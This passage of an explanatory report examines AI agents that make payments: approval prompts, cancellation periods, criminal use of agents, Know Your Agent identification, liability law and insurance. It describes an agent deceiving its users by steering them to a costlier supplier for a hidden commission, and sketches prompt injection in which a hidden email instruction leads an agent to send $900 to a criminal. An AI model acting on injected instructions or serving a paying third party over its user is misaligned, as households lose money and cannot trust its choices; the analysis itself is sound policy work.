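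These habits make Forestell's thousand approvals weaker evidence than they appear, because a long run of approvals may reflect habit more than trust. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) reports that Mastercard similarly expects shoppers to give agents more authority after repeated successful purchases. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

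### Two bad payments in a hundred

Suppose an agent wants to make 100 payments, and two are bad: the $1,426 electricity payment and a $300 payment to someone posing as the household's plumber. Assume the user needs a minute to examine each payment and would recognise either bad one. If the agent has to ask for approval only when the payee is new or the amount is unusually large, it asks about both bad payments and six legitimate ones.

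| What the user does | Minutes spent | Bad payments stopped, on average | Chance that both go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines all 100 prompts | 100 | 2 | 0% |
| Examines one in ten at random and approves the rest | 10 | 0.2 | 81% |
| Examines the eight prompts that the rule produces | 8 | 2 | 0% |

Asking about every payment fully protects a user who reads every prompt, but it costs $25 of their time at $15 an hour. It does little to protect an inattentive user. It is fairly realistic to assume that such a user examines one prompt in ten, since someone who caught bad payments at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers would stop only 0.27 of the two bad payments on average. The rule protects the user as well as full attention to every payment does, for $2 of their time. A quarter of its prompts are about bad payments, compared with one in 50 when the agent asks about every payment, so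 the user has more reason to take each prompt seriously.

The rule does this well only because both bad payments are of the kinds it checks for. If the second were $45 of the wrong dog food from the usual shop, the rule would miss it and stop one bad payment instead of two, which is still five times as many as the inattentive user stops on average.

A criminal who knows the rule could keep each payment below the threshold. The criminal could also break into the email of a company the household already pays and send new bank details. The wallet should therefore recognise payees by account number, so that a familiar name with a new account still triggers a prompt.

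### Deciding when to ask

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a general rule in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. The software sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. For example, a wallet might block any cryptocurrency transfer to an unknown address, pay the usual phone bill by card, and ask before the first payment to a plumber.

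Misclassified actions are the main weakness of this design, though payments are easier to classify than most actions because ordinary software can check their details.

In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that asking users to approve only risky actions was the one approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, but that no product had adopted it. MetaMask's Agent Wallet is at least a partial example, since it asks the owner to confirm a transaction if its scan flags a threat.

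Letting users set the rules worked badly in Yan's experiment. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, and 31 of its 35 members chose "ask" for spending money. This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but its rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action. When the assistant asked about the insurance and the lounge pass, people in this group approved each 61% of the time. Yan assigned some of the group's members after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison, but the result suggests that people don't automatically read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them.

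People may pay more attention to a whole plan than to individual requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at finding dangerous steps. But a household can spot a mistake more easily in one monthly list than in ten separate prompts if the list shows, for example, last month's $142.60 next to this month's $1,426.

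### Time to cancel

A bank or wallet could also tell the user about a payment and wait before sending it. People who send money abroad from the United States generally have 30 minutes to cancel for a full refund, as long as the recipient hasn't received the money. British banks can hold a payment for up to four working days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

A cancellation period differs from approval mainly in what happens if the user does nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent pause if nobody answers its request, but with a cancellation period, the payment goes ahead. A user who reads one notice in ten would therefore still miss both bad payments 81% of the time, if nothing else happened during the wait.

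But during the delay, the real plumber's invoice might arrive, another member of the household might see the notice, or the bank might receive complaints about the impostor's account. A delay also helps when an agent repeats a mistake, because a household that notices one duplicate order can cancel the others still waiting.

The wait is most valuable for blockchain and instant transfers, and less valuable for a card payment that the user can dispute. The bank or wallet has to enforce the wait, as with a spending limit. For example, a smart account could hold any transfer to a new address for 24 hours.

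The same hold would stop an agent from buying the last concert tickets or paying a new company on the day a bill is due. The wallet could let the user skip the wait by approving the payment, but a scammer who is hurrying the user would tell them to approve it.

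## How criminals could use agents that can pay

Spending limits, approval prompts and cancellation periods protect an agent's owner from a bad payment. They don't help when the owner is a criminal, who can set the limits to suit the fraud and will approve every payment.

Most of the documented cases involve AI that deceives people, not agents that pay. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering. In its July update on cryptocurrency, FATF (2026) described attackers who used fake profiles and deepfake video job interviews to win victims' trust. They then persuaded the victims to install malware or grant access to their wallets, and stole more than $1 million, mostly in stablecoins. FATF's earlier risk survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, describes how criminals impersonated senior executives on a video call and told a firm's finance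 chief to send $25 million. In both cases, people handed over the money or access. When FATF discusses agents, it mostly describes what they "may" or "could" do.

Police figures don't measure how often criminals use AI agents. The City of London Police counted 956 AI-linked frauds in 2025/26, up from 193, according to a headline in AMLP Forum's *FATF reports progress in strengthening global defences against money laundering*. That count covers all kinds of AI, and better recording may explain part of the rise. Investigators can also miss an agent's involvement, because a bank sees the payment but not the software that decided to make it.

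### What an agent adds to a script

Criminals automated fraud long before language models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against three ticket brokers, alleging that they had used software and hundreds of false accounts to buy tens of thousands of tickets. In December 2022 attackers got into about 35,000 PayPal accounts by automatically trying passwords leaked elsewhere. An ordinary script can repeat one task quickly, but it tends to fail when a website changes or somebody asks it a question.

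An agent can adapt to an unfamiliar checkout page, so a thief with stolen card numbers wouldn't need a separate script for each shop. In the case Hong described, three agents allegedly took more than 600,000 card records. This is evidence that criminals use agents to steal payment data, but not that agents then bought anything with it. A card issuer can still decline a stolen card, whether a person, a script or an agent enters the number.

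In an account takeover, a criminal who gets into someone else's account often has to pass further checks before moving money. Europol, the EU's police agency, told FATF that skilled criminals use AI to copy a victim's login details and browser behaviour. An agent could also answer follow-up questions or talk to support staff, but this is a forecast about combining known abilities, not a confirmed case.

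Agents could make more scams profitable by lowering the cost of talking to victims. Investment scams need people to do this, and FATF reports that criminals often lure or traffic workers into scam compounds and force them to take part. As an invented example, suppose one conversation in 1,000 brings in $500 and each takes a person six minutes. The scam would earn $5 per hour of work. An agent that cost one cent per conversation would bring in the same $500 for $10. Frauds that once earned too little to be worth the trouble could then become profitable, even if the agent is no more persuasive than a person.

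None of this requires the agent to have payment authority, since the victim sends the money. Payment authority matters more for what happens afterwards.

### Moving stolen money

Money laundering means moving the proceeds of crime so that they look legitimate or become hard to trace. FATF lists "fully automated laundering pipelines operated by AI agents" among potential risks it calls "known-unknowns". In one of its four scenarios, agents spread payments across hundreds of recruits' bank accounts and launder millions of dollars a month through gambling and gaming sites. FATF writes that several of the scenarios draw on real cases, but it doesn't identify which ones or which details are real, so this scenario is weak evidence that agents have laundered money this way.

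Criminals can launder billions of dollars without agents. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, and doesn't attribute this to AI. Launderers depend heavily on people who lend their accounts and companies that ask few questions. An agent can't replace either, but it could produce convincing invoices to answer a bank's questions.

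Agents could help launderers more by moving money quickly. A stablecoin issuer once froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the Cambodian group. The group later launched its own dollar stablecoin and marketed it as immune to freezing. An agent that moved funds within minutes might also escape a freeze. A script can move funds that quickly too, but an agent might choose a different route when an exchange refuses a transfer. Every such move on a public blockchain leaves a permanent record for investigators.

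Governments would have trouble measuring any of this. In FATF's survey, 58 of 66 governments rated direct transfers between private wallets as high risk, but only 31 of 133 said they collect and assess data on the size of that market. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, a group of banks, public authorities and others, says criminals "rent fraud kits, laundering services, and AI agents". The executive summary of its *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) doesn't specify what the rented agents do, so they may write messages rather than move money.

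### Agents that pay for their own computers

An agent can buy data, computing power and access to language models through x402 or the Machine Payments Protocol, a similar system from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo. A criminal could use these protocols to build an agent that funds itself through fraud, and it might keep running after its operator loses interest or goes to prison.

Neither of FATF's reports describes a case of this. Criminals can already rent computers with stolen cards or cryptocurrency, so the new protocols mostly save them some work. FATF warns that criminals may avoid commercial AI companies' safeguards by running downloadable models on their own hardware, but they would then have much less use for an agent that can pay for computers.

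### Honest agents look suspicious

Like banks, payment firms have trouble telling honest agents from thieves. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub gives the example of a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with no sign of a person using the website. He considers this suspicious by the old standards but perfectly routine for an agent (Daly, 2026, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*).

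| What the payment firm sees | Why it can suggest fraud | How an honest agent can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| No mouse movements or pauses | A script is probably filling in the page | The agent uses an automated browser |
| A location that doesn't match the customer's | Someone may have stolen the card | The agent runs on a server in another country |
| One device acting for many customers | A criminal may control all the accounts | One company runs many customers' agents |
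| Money leaving an account as soon as it arrives | The account holder may be passing on stolen money | The agent moves idle cash into savings |

FATF lists the last three among the warning signs that financial intelligence units use. They still have some use, but a payment firm needs more information to interpret them.

Blocking suspicious orders can also become more expensive as more honest customers use agents. Take a shop that receives 1,000 orders a month from cloud servers, half of them fraudulent. Each fraud costs the shop $80 and each honest order earns it $5. Blocking all 1,000 orders prevents $40,000 of fraud and gives up $2,500 of profit. If agents then become popular and the honest orders grow from 500 to 9,500, the same rule still prevents $40,000 of fraud but gives up $47,500 of profit. The shop would do better to remove the rule and accept the fraud. Visa's *Security and Trust*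 describes the same trade-off, noting that blocking malicious bots protects a business but blocking authorised agents "forfeits a sale".

### Know Your Agent

The payments industry's answer is to identify honest agents so that they don't have to look like people. It calls this Know Your Agent, after the Know Your Customer checks that banks make before opening an account. According to PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent*, such a system has to establish who and what the agent is, confirm what it is allowed to do, hold it accountable for its actions and monitor its behaviour.

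Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol handles part of this with signed requests that a shop can check, much as Web Bot Auth does. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* explains that the shop can then tell the card issuer that a verified agent started the payment. Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, uses payment tokens for agents and Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the user authorised. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that in September both companies released more products for managing agent risk.

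If 9,000 of the honest orders in the shop example and 100 of the fraudulent ones were signed, the shop could accept signed orders and block the rest. It would prevent $32,000 of fraud and lose $2,500 in profit, so the cloud-server rule would be worth having again. The signed fraudulent orders would still cost it $8,000.

Businesses have begun trying these systems. Daly describes a live pilot in which Billtrust, which runs software for suppliers, uses Visa's protocol to recognise a buyer's agent. The payment company BILL then completes the approved invoice payment. In another, an agent belonging to the South Korean card company Hyundai Card managed euros in an account with Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. When the agent asked to exchange currency, Kinexys checked its identity and compared the request with a signed mandate. The Kinexys agent could then make the trade, pass it to a person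 or refuse it.

Both pilots involve established companies that agreed to take part, so they can show whether the technology recognises a legitimate agent but are a poor test of whether it keeps criminals out.

The joint work by Visa, Mastercard and Ant International could also save developers from repeating every check for each network. Under the plan Ant International (2026) announced in September, each agent would be linked to a validated person or business, pass an assessment of its security and behaviour, and be monitored continuously. Each network would still make its own decisions. In Singapore, the work runs through a platform that the country's financial regulator convened. It builds on a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime.

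It isn't always clear whom to link an agent to. Mao and colleagues ask whether the "customer" in money laundering checks is the person who deployed the agent, the company that made its model or the developer of its framework. They propose that the deployer prove their legal identity before the agent starts work, and that the company running the infrastructure monitor the agent's payments. This suits an agent on a commercial platform, but someone who runs an agent at home with their own cryptocurrency keys may have no such company to monitor its payments.

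International guidance has not settled the question either, as FATF's July update recommends no rule specifically for AI agents. It advises authorities to strengthen supervision of cryptocurrency businesses, taking into account their controls against deepfakes and false identities, investigators' own use of AI, and information sharing with private companies. National regulators have helped spread FATF's earlier warnings. For example, the Isle of Man's gambling regulator publicised FATF's survey of AI risks in January (Isle of Man GSC, *FATF release AI and Deepfake Horizon Scan*, 2026).

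### A verified agent can still commit fraud

Something similar happened with website security certificates, which browsers used to show as a padlock. A certificate proves that the visitor has a private connection to a particular web address, but many people took the padlock as a sign that the site was honest. By the end of 2020, more than 80% of phishing sites had a certificate, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body.

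An agent's signature has the same limitation. It can prove that an order came from a well-known shopping assistant, but a thief can use that assistant too. The registered owner may be a real person who lent their name to a criminal for a fee. Someone may also have stolen the agent's key, or changed its instructions after it passed its assessment. Even an honest owner's agent can have a valid signature while following a stranger's hidden instructions.

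Mao and colleagues point out that a credential doesn't reveal an agent's operating policies, and that one attacker can create many identities. How much this helps the attacker depends on how quickly the network cuts off a bad identity. If a verified identity costs a criminal $100 and each fraudulent order brings in $80, the criminal loses $20 if the network cuts off the identity after one order, but makes $1,500 if it does so after 20. Registration therefore does little to stop criminals without continuous monitoring and quick cancellation.

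Wagman argues that Know Your Agent should verify an agent's identity and authority, and also whether the agent used that authority as its owner intended. This check would help an owner whose agent had misbehaved, but it wouldn't stop a criminal whose agent did as it was told. Payment firms would therefore still have to look for stolen cards and suspicious payments.

### Who loses from strict identification

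If every agent were tied to a verified owner, a shop could block someone who kept returning with new agents, and police could get a name from the registrar instead of starting from a server's address. Owners who know they can be traced may also be more careful. According to GCFFC, no institution is currently responsible for determining who controls a cryptocurrency wallet.

How much privacy an agent's owner loses depends a lot on what the shop sees. If the agent shows the same identifier everywhere, companies can link its owner's purchases from a pharmacy, a bookshop and a political campaign, even without learning the owner's name. A central register of owners would also attract thieves. The bribed support staff at Coinbase showed how much damage people can do with records alone.

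A less intrusive system would let the agent prove that an approved company had checked its owner, without revealing who the owner was. The agent could show each shop a different identifier, and the approved company would disclose the name only if it received a lawful request. Wagman also wants companies to be able to verify a user's conditions without exposing private instructions unnecessarily, and GCFFC reports that privacy-enhancing technologies can make information sharing compatible with data protection. But separate identifiers would make it harder for shops to notice that the same owner had defrauded all of them, and customers would have to trust the company that held the names.

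Small developers would pay more per user for certification. If an assessment cost $10,000, a developer with a million users would pay one cent per user, while one with 200 users would pay $50. Many of the 500 honest orders that the shop blocked for lack of a signature could come from small developers' agents, or from people who run their own. Shared certification would reduce the cost of dealing with several networks, but if every network relied on the same assessment, one rejection could be much more damaging. It would also give large payment companies considerable influence over who may build a shopping agent.

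Strict checks at shops and banks also leave other routes open to criminals. Gong notes that regulated finance requires identity checks before software can take part, while decentralised finance, which runs on blockchain programs instead of accounts at a company, already lets software-controlled wallets trade without them. In FATF's survey, 132 of 142 governments had not identified any decentralised finance operation in their territory that qualifies for regulation under its standards. A criminal blocked by the checks may move to decentralised finance, which isn't an option for a small developer whose users want to buy groceries.

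Identification requirements could instead depend on the possible harm. A shop might sell a two-cent piece of data to an anonymous agent, ask for a signature before selling a $60 kettle, and require a verified owner for $500 of gift cards, which are easy to resell. This would spare many small developers the full assessment. It would also tempt criminals to make many small purchases, so the shop would need to cap anonymous buyers' combined spending. A criminal could then shut out honest anonymous buyers by using up the allowance.

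## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

Even an agent with a verified owner will sometimes pay wrongly. Under US payment law, who bears the loss depends mostly on whether the customer authorised the payment. This test works well for a stolen card, but less well for an agent that had permission to pay and used it badly.

The table shows who would probably bear the loss in four cases.

| What happens | US bank transfer | US credit card |
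|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the household's login or card number from the agent's company and spends $900 | The bank, except for up to $50 if the household reports the theft quickly | The card issuer or the shop |
| Told to spend at most $200 on a heater, the agent buys one for $310 | The household | The household |
| Asked to "sort out the electricity", the agent switches to a supplier that costs $15 a month more | The household | The household |
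| Told to buy dog food for under $50, the agent picks a $45 bag that the household dislikes | The household | The household, unless the shop sent the wrong bag |

The household might still recover money from the shop or the agent's developer. Regulators wrote these rules with human borrowers and thieves in mind, so parts of the table are predictions about how the rules would apply to agents.

### After a customer shares a password

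Regulation E covers electronic transfers from US consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers started by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, which is a card, code or other means of getting into the account.

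The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this exception when a relative or colleague has permission to make transfers but exceeds it. The consumer is fully liable for any transfers made before they tell the bank that this person no longer has permission. If the rule also covers agents, the household has to pay for the $310 heater, because the $200 limit was an instruction the bank never saw.

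A Reuters story that Dunya News carried in October made a broader claim. It stated, without naming a source, that transactions "cannot be deemed unauthorized" if the customer shared the credentials. This is probably right about an agent that misuses a password its user gave it, but it is wrong as a general rule:

- If a hacker steals the password from a company the customer shared it with, the hacker's transfer is unauthorised. The CFPB gives the example of a merchant, lender or employer, and an AI company seems no different.
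- A customer whom a criminal tricks into revealing a password has not "furnished" it, so transfers by the criminal are also unauthorised.
- Once the customer tells the bank that the agent may no longer make transfers, later ones lose the exception.

Federal law forbids banks from waiving these protections in their terms, and a customer's negligence doesn't increase their liability for an unauthorised transfer. So when Wells Fargo and other banks warn that customers are responsible for their agents, they may be right about an agent's own mistakes, but they can't make a customer pay for a hacker's transfer.

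How much a customer can lose to a theft depends on how quickly they report it. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets the limits. Suppose a customer learns on Monday that a thief has their login. If they tell the bank by Wednesday, they can lose at most $50. If they wait until Friday and the thief takes $900 on Thursday, they can lose up to $500, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have prevented the transfer.

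A household that never reads its statements can lose much more. It has 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer to report it. After that, it has unlimited liability for further transfers that a timely report would have stopped. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, adds that card networks typically promise customers zero liability for unauthorised debit card payments, with some exclusions.

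### Software is not a person

Regulation E refers to transfers by a "person", defined in the version Lexaris reproduces as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so a customer might argue that the exception for people who were given access can't apply to it.

This argument probably wouldn't help with the heater. If the agent is only a tool, the household started the transfer, so the transfer wasn't unauthorised. If the company running the agent counts as the person who started it, the household still pays because it gave that company access.

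Prompt injection is a much harder case. Suppose a criminal hides instructions in an email, and the agent follows them and sends the criminal $900. The household can argue that the criminal started the transfer without authority, using the agent as a tool. The bank can answer that the criminal never obtained the password, and that the household had given it to the software that made the transfer.

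The law treats the closest human cases differently. A customer who gives a scammer a password is protected from the scammer's transfers, but a customer who is persuaded to send the money usually isn't. An agent that obeys a hostile email resembles the second customer, except that the household never decided to send anything. This question hasn't been tested in court, and the CFPB's guidance, which mostly dates from 2021, doesn't address it.

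It is also unclear whether the company that provides an agent's wallet has to investigate mistakes. The same guidance requires a non-bank company to do so if it issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers. The provider of a wallet that draws on a debit card might meet this test. But in ChatGPT Wallet the card network issues the payment token, so OpenAI could argue that it hasn't issued an access device.

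### Credit cards protect against thieves and bad sellers

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, protects theft victims more. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The cardholder owes nothing if a thief orders online using only the details printed on the card.

The regulation is similar to Regulation E in how it treats a trusted person who overspends, so the household would still pay for the $310 heater. It also counts a payment as authorised if the user had "apparent authority", which generally means that the cardholder's own conduct made the permission look real. FindLaw's *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc* shows how a cardholder can create apparent authority by accident. An accounting manager charged personal purchases to a company card account, and the company kept paying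 the bills. A federal appeals court held in 2004 that repeatedly paying after notice of the charges could give the manager apparent authority. A household that pays several months of odd charges made by its agent might find it harder to dispute the next one.

A limit that the card issuer knows about could change who bears the loss. If the household sets a $200 limit on a payment token and the issuer still approves a $310 payment, the household can argue that it told the issuer in advance that larger payments were unauthorised. This is a much stronger argument than pointing to an instruction in a private chat, though it is also untested.

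Credit card customers can dispute some purchases they authorised. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* covers goods that arrive late, in the wrong quantity or different from what the buyer agreed to, such as cat food instead of dog food. It doesn't cover disputes about the quality of goods the customer has accepted. The customer has 60 days from the statement to complain in writing, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates for up to 90 days.

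A cardholder who has tried to resolve a complaint with a merchant can also raise it with the card issuer. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of home, and state law determines where an online purchase takes place. The $45 dog food costs too little to qualify. Wagman's $5,000 holiday costs enough, but the airline and hotel supplied what the agent ordered, so the family has no complaint against them.

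### Contracts that no person has read

If the household has no claim against its bank, it might still try to cancel its contract with the seller. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law on electronic contracts. In the Massachusetts version, *Automated transactions; contracts* allows software on both sides to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did. The household therefore can't cancel the heater order just because nobody saw it.

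The federal law on electronic signatures, which Justia reproduces, likewise prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because software made it, provided the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The household could argue that a $310 purchase wasn't attributable to it because it had set a $200 limit. The shop would reply that it couldn't have known about the limit. The drafters of the 1999 act treated such software as its user's tool, but they anticipated in their commentary that AI might one day act autonomously and left courts to adapt.

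The act does let people undo some mistakes. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) interprets section 10 as letting customers reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. That interpretation may be too generous, because the section covers errors an individual makes in dealing with someone else's software. A person who types 11 bags instead of one into a shop's chatbot, and gets no chance to correct it, could cancel by promptly telling the shop and returning the goods. If the household's own agent orders 11 bags, the individual hasn't made the error, so the section may not apply.

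Stanford Law School recommends that agent providers let customers review a purchase before it becomes final, partly because a customer who doesn't correct an error has arguably accepted it. An approval prompt can therefore shift a loss to the customer, even one who barely looked at the prompt. This gives providers a legal reason to keep asking for approval, even if the prompts catch few mistakes.

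The household could also make a claim against the agent's provider. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that providers manage this risk with contract terms, features that prevent errors, and logs of what the agent did. Contract terms often limit what a customer can recover, and suing over a $110 overspend is rarely worthwhile. The provider also usually holds the log the household would need to prove its case.

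### Consent and refunds in the EU and UK

European law puts more weight on whether the customer consented to the particular payment. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive and Britain's 2017 regulations based on it, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer whose card or login was stolen can lose at most €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK, and usually nothing if the bank failed to require strong authentication. Strong authentication means checking two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

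In Britain, customers who were grossly negligent with their credentials can lose the whole amount. If a thief steals a customer's login from an AI company, the bank might try to refuse a refund on the grounds that the customer should never have shared the login, but the bank would have to prove gross negligence. An American bank can't refuse a refund because the customer was negligent.

Who bears the loss on the $310 heater is harder to predict in Europe than in the United States, because the European rules don't expressly make a customer liable for a payment by a trusted person who exceeds their authority. The household can argue that it consented only to payments of up to $200. The bank can answer that it received consent in the agreed form, or that sharing the login was grossly negligent.

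European law also lets licensed payment initiation companies ask a customer's bank to send a transfer without the customer's password. The bank generally has to cooperate if the customer consents. If the payment turns out to be unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first, so the customer doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. The bank can then recover the money from the initiation company if that company was responsible.

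Each of these payments usually requires strong authentication, but in Britain a customer can authenticate once to set up variable recurring payments, and set limits on the size of each payment and the total per period. Since 2022 the largest British banks have had to support them for transfers between a customer's own accounts. An agent working through a licensed company could use them to move idle cash into savings, the task American banks are reluctant to allow.

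Refund rights depend on who starts the payment. If an electricity company collects far more by direct debit than the customer could reasonably have expected, and the customer hadn't agreed to an exact amount, the customer has eight weeks to claim a refund. That right could cover a $1,426 direct debit on a $142.60 bill, but not a $1,426 transfer that the agent started.

British banks must also reimburse many victims of scams who sent the money themselves. The maximum is £85,000 for most domestic bank transfers, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rules were written for cases where a criminal deceives a consumer, so it is untested whether they protect someone whose agent was deceived. If they don't, a customer who is tricked into paying a fake plumber's invoice could get the money back, but not if their agent was the one tricked.

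In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed on a new EU payment services regulation. It would require refunds for some customers deceived by criminals posing as their bank, but it has a long transition period, so the 2015 directive still governs payments. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority began a review in January 2026 of how AI, including more autonomous agents, could change retail finance, but the review doesn't change anyone's refund rights.

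Shoppers in the EU and UK also have 14 days to return most goods they buy online, without giving a reason. An unopened bag of dog food would normally qualify, although the buyer may have to pay for postage. Flights and hotel bookings for specific dates don't qualify, so this right wouldn't cover Wagman's holiday. The United States has no general equivalent for online shopping.

### A wallet with nobody to ask for a refund

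If the household controls its own cryptocurrency keys, it bears the loss in all four cases unless the recipient returns the money. A $900 theft would cost it the full $900, compared with nothing on an American credit card and perhaps $50 from a bank account. Regulation E doesn't help, because it gives customers rights against a financial institution and none is involved here.

A company that holds cryptocurrency for its customers may have more responsibility. In 2023 a federal judge in New York let claims against the exchange Uphold proceed under the law behind Regulation E. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed applying that law more clearly to stablecoins and similar payment methods, but withdrew the proposal that May. EU rules make a company that stores customers' crypto assets liable for losses it causes, up to the market value of the lost assets. None of this helps the customer much when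 the company's systems work properly and the customer's own agent signs a bad payment.

Private promises such as MetaMask's loss cover fill part of this gap, but the company sets the terms.

### Existing rules or a new one

Bank of America gave unsettled liability as one reason for its restrictions, and Albu reports that officials think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

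According to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026), FIS, which supplies payment technology to banks, told a House hearing on December 2 that the existing rules of the payment system an agent uses should determine liability. That approach would be quick and familiar, but under those rules a household usually bears the loss when its agent exceeds a private instruction, and its rights depend on a payment method that the agent may have chosen.

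A New York enforcement attorney proposed instead that AI providers bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, speaking at the November conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). The panel also discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated, since a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed.

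Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears each loss, for example whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose agents make a million payments, one in 1,000 is wrong, and each mistake costs $50, for a total of $50,000. If the provider runs an automated check that costs one cent per payment and catches 80% of the mistakes, it spends $10,000 to prevent $40,000 in losses. Having users spend a minute examining every payment would take $250,000 worth of their time.

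The provider should clearly run the check, but it gains little from spending the $10,000 if users bear the losses. If it has to cover the losses, the check saves it $30,000. The weakness of making the provider cover them is that somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. A $310 purchase under a $200 limit is easy to identify as one, but a provider that had to refund every disappointing bag of dog food would attract dishonest claims and might constantly ask for approval.

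The card industry had a much simpler liability question to settle when it introduced chip cards. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, but shops had to buy new terminals to read it. From October 2015, US card networks shifted certain counterfeit-card losses from the card issuer to the shop if the shop had no chip terminal. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. The shift in liability wasn't the only cause, and some criminals moved to online fraud, where the chip doesn't help.

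A similar rule could work for signed mandates. A shop that sold green shoes when the mandate allowed only red or blue would pay for the return, and a wallet company that approved $890 against a $100 limit would cover the excess. The records would show who had skipped a check, but not whether "sort out the electricity" included permission to change supplier. The chip model therefore works much better when an agent breaks a clear limit than when it misreads a vague request.

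### Insuring an agent's mistakes

Wagman also argues that insurers can price a risk once it is clear who bears it. If an agent makes 120 payments a year, gets one in 1,000 wrong and loses $100 on each mistake, the expected loss is $12 a year. An insurer that added 50% for its costs and profit would charge $18 a year, which many households would probably accept.

However, mistakes can share a cause. The insurer would collect $18 million a year from a million customers, but it would owe $100 million if one faulty update cost each of them $100 on the same morning. It would need large reserves, its own insurance or a cap on total payouts, and a cap could leave customers without cover in the event they feared most.

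Insurance can also make agents safer if the price depends on how people use them. An insurer might charge less for a wallet with a low spending limit and a list of approved payees, or refuse to cover an agent that has the household's bank password. But if the insurer pays every claim without question, the household has less reason to check its statements and the provider has less reason to fix the agent.

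### An agent that works for someone else

An agent may deliberately recommend a worse deal because its provider earns a commission. Suppose two electricity companies offer the same service, one for $80 a month and the other for $95, and the more expensive company pays the agent's provider $60 for each new customer. The agent recommends the $95 plan, and the household loses $180 a year. The household authorised the payments and the supplier delivers the electricity, so neither the bank nor the card issuer has anything to refund.

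Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty for this problem, modelled partly on the rules for brokers and financial advisers. The provider would have to disclose payments from merchants and meet enforceable standards about whose interests the agent serves. The law can already require a human agent who takes a secret commission to hand it over to the client, but an AI company may deny in its terms that it has any such relationship with its users.

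Disclosure alone would probably do little, because people who barely read approval prompts are unlikely to study a note about commissions. A stronger rule would ban payments that affect the agent's choice, or require the provider to pass them on to the user. An auditor could test compliance by giving the agent the same request many times, with and without a commission on one option. If the commission changed how often the agent chose that option, the provider would have to explain why.

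PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that a group of global banks has raised concerns about agentic commerce. A duty of loyalty that applied to everyone would also cover the banks' own assistants, and banks have little incentive to let those assistants recommend a rival's savings account.

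## What evidence would justify giving agents more authority

Visa's Jack Forestell suggested that shoppers might stop checking an agent's purchases after perhaps a thousand approvals. A thousand good payments are evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on what it is meant to show.

### A claim that a trial can test

"AI agents are safe enough to pay bills" is too vague for any trial to settle. A claim that a trial could settle names the agent, its tools, its limits, the kind of payment and the acceptable loss. For the household's agent, it might be:

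*When version 3 of this agent pays emailed phone and utility bills, using a token limited to $200 per payment, its wrong payments cost customers less than two cents per payment on average.*

Evidence that an agent handles payments well is specific to the task and inputs it was tested on. An agent with a good record of paying phone bills might do worse with photographed bills, and that record is weak evidence that it can book hotels.

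The people running the trial also need to define a wrong payment before they start. For bills, they could count a payment as wrong if it goes to the wrong payee, differs from the amount billed, pays a bill the agent has already paid, or breaks the household's rules. Software can check all of these. Scoring whether an agent chose the right hotel is much harder, so bills are a better place to start than holiday bookings.

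A claim that an agent rarely pays wrongly should also specify a minimum amount of useful work, such as paying 98% of bills on time, because an agent that refuses every bill never pays wrongly.

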